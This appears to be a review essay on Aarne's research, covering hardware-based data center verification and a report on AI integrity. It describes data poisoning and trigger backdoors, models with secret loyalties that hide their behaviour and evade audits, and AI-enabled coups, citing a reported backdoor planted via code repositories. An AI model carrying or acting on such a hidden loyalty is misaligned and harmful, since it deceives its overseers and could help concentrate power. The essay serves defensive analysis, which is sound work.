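Aarne gave a short talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, which the research organization FAR.AI posted on May 31, 2025 (Aarne, 2025). He starts from attestation and confidential computing, which already let outsiders check individual chips and the code they run, and proposes extending this "patchwork" to a whole data center. For the physical side, he suggests tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view and verifiable controls on who enters.

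According to the talk, companies have a reason to build such a system before any treaty exists. An AI developer could show customers and regulators that it was meeting its security requirements from moment to moment, and could deploy its models abroad more safely. Governments might later use the same equipment to check that a model had certain safeguards, or that it reasoned in text humans can read. Aarne said this would take more research and precise technical standards, because governments cannot require or negotiate over something nobody has defined.

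In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Aarne is also sixth among its 27 authors, who are listed roughly by contribution and did not all endorse every claim. The report finds that states could already verify some agreements, such as those to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to verify, which is another reason for caution about the drone proposals in Part III.

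The Oxford report describes several obstacles to building new verification mechanisms into AI chips. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate, the new chips would take years to spread, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues write that these challenges have "no obvious solution" and recommend two other approaches. One uses the confidential computing features that some chips already have. The other adds new verification hardware to the data center's network. They think this hardware might take as little as several months to develop and deploy, but acknowledge open questions about its cost and difficulty at scale. In both approaches, the equipment records a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and code. A neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected then checks the originals without showing them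 to either side.

This is a serious objection to building flexHEGs into the AI chip, but a much weaker one to putting them in the network interface controller, where Petrie and Aarne recommend starting. Aaron Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They discuss placing guarantee hardware beside the chip, and regard a more secure version inside it as desirable in perhaps three to five years. Neither work is a fully independent test of the idea, since Aarne co-wrote the Oxford report with Scher, who is thanked in Part I for his comments.

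## What does he work on now?

Aarne has recently extended his work from AI chips to the models that run on them. As of August 2026, MATS described him as research lead for compute policy at IAPS and said he was setting up a new workstream there called Institutional Resilience. He had also worked on ways to counter "risks of extreme power concentration," including AI integrity, which means keeping AI systems free from secret or unauthorized changes that could compromise their behavior.

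IAPS has been less consistent about his title. A draft of its compute page from August 2025 lists him as a consultant, as does a report he co-wrote in early 2026. By June 2026, its *Compute Policy* page listed him as research lead, which agrees with MATS. But that August, his personal IAPS page still listed him as a consultant who often works with the compute team. He probably became research lead in the first half of 2026 and nobody updated his personal page, though he may be doing the job as a consultant.

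Amanda El-Dakhakhni, whom Rethink Priorities hired in 2022, directs Aarne's team, and Diego Duchi, a former head of AI policy at the British Treasury, is associate director. The team still works on hardware-enabled mechanisms and the enforcement of export controls. IAPS says in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) that the Chip Security Act incorporated the institute's research on location verification. If so, Aarne's paper with Brass may have influenced the bill more directly than Foster's account suggests. However, IAPS does not specify which research, and it has an interest in claiming credit.

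The Institutional Resilience workstream seems to have published nothing as of early December 2026, and its exact subject is not public. The best clue is that executive director Jenny Marron, in the same review, called for "institutions prepared for capabilities advancing faster than our understanding" and for protection against dangerous concentrations of power.

Aarne's main collaborator on the newer subjects is Dave Banerjee, a computer science graduate of Columbia University who joined the compute team after a fellowship at IAPS. MATS lists Aarne as part of Banerjee's stream, a group in which trainees do research with particular mentors. Both men are among the five writers of the compute team's newsletter, according to Reletter's *The Substrate*. Banerjee was already writing in 2025 about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in AI models to advance the interests of someone their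 users do not know about. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, he warned that such models could help someone centralize power or stage a coup.

### Tampering with AI models

Aarne and Banerjee's main joint work is *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report with Banerjee as lead author that was on the IAPS website by March 2026. It starts from the three aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, confidentiality mostly means preventing theft of a model's weights or training data, and availability means keeping the service running. Companies lose money when their service goes down, and the research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no equivalent framework and gets too little attention.

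Tampering is harder to find in an AI model than in ordinary software. Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions, so a reviewer can look for one that should not be there. A model learns its behavior from huge amounts of data, and an attacker who corrupts some of that data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run, and developers can usually catch it by measuring performance. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The mildest form is a systematic political bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Testers can find this by asking enough political questions, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

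A basic backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a sign that it is working on government software. The most advanced form, a sophisticated secret loyalty, needs no trigger. The model itself works out when and how to help the attacker, and hides what it is doing. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat.

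The report opens with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular coding model so that it writes insecure software for American users. Banerjee had told the same story in an earlier essay on The Substrate, but doubted there that the attack would go unnoticed. A backdoor that affected all American software would activate so often that the developer would probably find it in testing. One with an obscure trigger would be easier to hide but would affect far fewer systems. This seems to be a serious limit on basic backdoors, and the report discusses it only in a footnote.

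There is little evidence of real attacks. The report's main example is a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which it says a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator created by planting text in public code repositories. In the earlier essay, Banerjee gave a different example, in which Pliny's public posts had accidentally created a backdoor in the model Grok 4, and said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. The report cites an account that Pliny co-wrote, so Banerjee may have learned of the DeepSeek case after writing the essay. Banerjee also looked into a Russian network of about 150 websites that had published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers, but found no good evidence that it had changed how any model behaves.

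The experimental evidence is stronger. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne use this result to show why filtering the data is not enough. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and its filter removes 99.9 percent of the malicious ones. The attacker would need to plant about 287 million tokens instead of 287,000, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. It also leaves out the useful data that a real filter would remove by mistake.

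### Four defenses and four requests to Washington

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four lines of defense, used together because none of them is mature.

Infrastructure security comes first. A company would limit who can change its models, data and filters, require several people to approve each change, and keep logs that nobody can alter. It would also regularly compare the digital fingerprint of the model it is running with that of the approved version, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. This is close to the attestation Aarne had proposed for chips. The comparison works poorly during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to check against. One possible answer is to make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could run it again and get the same model.

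Data auditing means filtering out malicious material, recording where the rest came from, and tracing bad behavior back to the examples that caused it. Model auditing examines the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box audits, in which testers see only the model's answers, are unlikely to reveal a backdoor or a secret loyalty. White-box audits also examine the model's internal workings and can often find backdoors that black-box audits miss, but they are expensive for large models.

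The last defense, in case the audits have failed, is AI control. The company assumes the model may secretly be working against it, so it gives the model narrow tasks in an isolated environment and monitors its actions and written reasoning.

All this would slow developers down, and some of it could create new risks. For example, if only a few employees know how the data filters work, the filters will be harder for an outsider to evade, but those employees gain power.

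Banerjee and Aarne do not expect companies to pay for enough of this work on their own, so they make four recommendations to the US government. The first is to organize exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to corrupt test models. Their precedent is a 1997 military exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose weaknesses in American networks. The exercises would begin with one or two volunteer companies.

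They also want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against attackers with about ten people and up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that could assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion to an operation.

Third, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a center where AI developers, data center operators and security agencies could share information about threats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan already called for a similar center for critical infrastructure that uses AI. Banerjee and Aarne would include the companies that build AI, and would protect them from antitrust claims when they share details of attacks. Finally, government research agencies such as DARPA would hire three program managers to fund work on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

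These are modest requests, and most are easy to defend even if the worst attacks never happen. Banerjee and Aarne say the package would not impose regulatory burdens on industry. But they suggest that the exercises could become mandatory by the third year for AI developers with large federal contracts or those the government designates as critical infrastructure.

### Secret loyalties and concentration of power

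Someone who wants to seize power usually needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways advanced AI could weaken this protection. Leaders could replace the people they depend on with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion or weapons development.

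AI integrity mainly addresses the second of these dangers. Other people can at least object to an openly loyal army before it is deployed. If the loyalty is secret, a government might buy the system, test it and depend on it without knowing there is anything to object to.

Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely attackers, but they also single out executives at AI companies. A chief executive can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence an internal investigation. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as warnings about powerful people whom nobody holds to account. Leaders at those companies hid wrongdoing for years, though none tried to take over a government.

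The report's recommendations are less suited to this danger than to foreign espionage, because they rely on the US government to run the exercises, write the standards and share the intelligence. This could help against a foreign service or a disloyal engineer, but it would be much less reassuring if the person seeking a secret loyalty were a senior American official, or a chief executive working with one.

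When the report came out, Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for an attacker, but might soon have them. Researchers have since found some warning signs. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that black-box audits fail to find them. It also mentions a commercial frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that would be a secret loyalty only if somebody had intended it. Neither finding shows a model scheming on its own across many situations, which is Banerjee and Aarne's main concern in the report.

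### How serious is the threat?

AI safety researchers have worried for years about models that develop hidden goals by accident, and a LessWrong essay on schemers' motives asks at the outset what is new about secret loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026), from May 2026, compares the two risks in detail. It argues that secret loyalties are a serious risk but easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Banerjee thanks Aarne and six others for discussions and feedback, but this does not show that Aarne agrees with him.

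Banerjee thinks a catastrophe would require three things. The attacker would have to be able to train the intended loyalty into a model, the model would have to hide it, and the model would need enough ability and access to act on it. He believes the first is met or nearly met, and he is least sure about the second. The third would be met once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. The attacker would still have to keep later training from erasing the loyalty.

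He gives five reasons to think defenders have an advantage. The first is that they could run the attacker's procedure themselves and learn what signs it leaves in a model, which nobody can do for a goal that arises by accident. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because a procedure might leave no usable signs.

He also expects attackers to have an AI do the technical work. They would have to tell it what they wanted in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor its employees' conversations with AI instead of trying to understand everything the AI does. But Banerjee says elsewhere in the essay that senior executives, who are among the people who worry him most, can bypass monitoring, so the method would be weakest against them.

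A third advantage is that one attacker is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, whereas accidental misalignment might affect all of them for the same reason. A government could therefore have models from several companies check one another's work. This requires several models of similar ability, but Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead.

The fourth reason is that catching a secret loyalty may expose the person behind it, and the company can then dismiss them or the authorities can prosecute them. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, may come back in the next training run. Banerjee acknowledges that foreign intelligence services are harder to stop this way. A head of government or a company's founder would also be harder to stop.

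Lastly, auditors could test a model for loyalty to each likely person, since there are not many. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, including senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 people if every insider with access to training is included. This is probably his most useful suggestion because companies could start now, but it depends on tests realistic enough to expose a disloyal model.

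These are good reasons to think the problem is manageable, but they don't support Banerjee's stronger claim that it is "strictly easier" than misalignment. Unlike an accidental flaw, a secret loyalty has a human designer trying to get it past the auditors. As Banerjee and Aarne point out about backdoors, an attacker can design one specifically to evade the available tests.

Banerjee wants to make attacks difficult and risky enough to deter people, but does not expect to make them impossible. This would deter executives only if somebody could catch them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Kwon and colleagues, recommends that AI companies restrict everyone's access to training systems, including executives', and that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the company whose model they are testing. Outsiders would probably have to check the restrictions too, since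 executives would otherwise be in charge of enforcing them on themselves.
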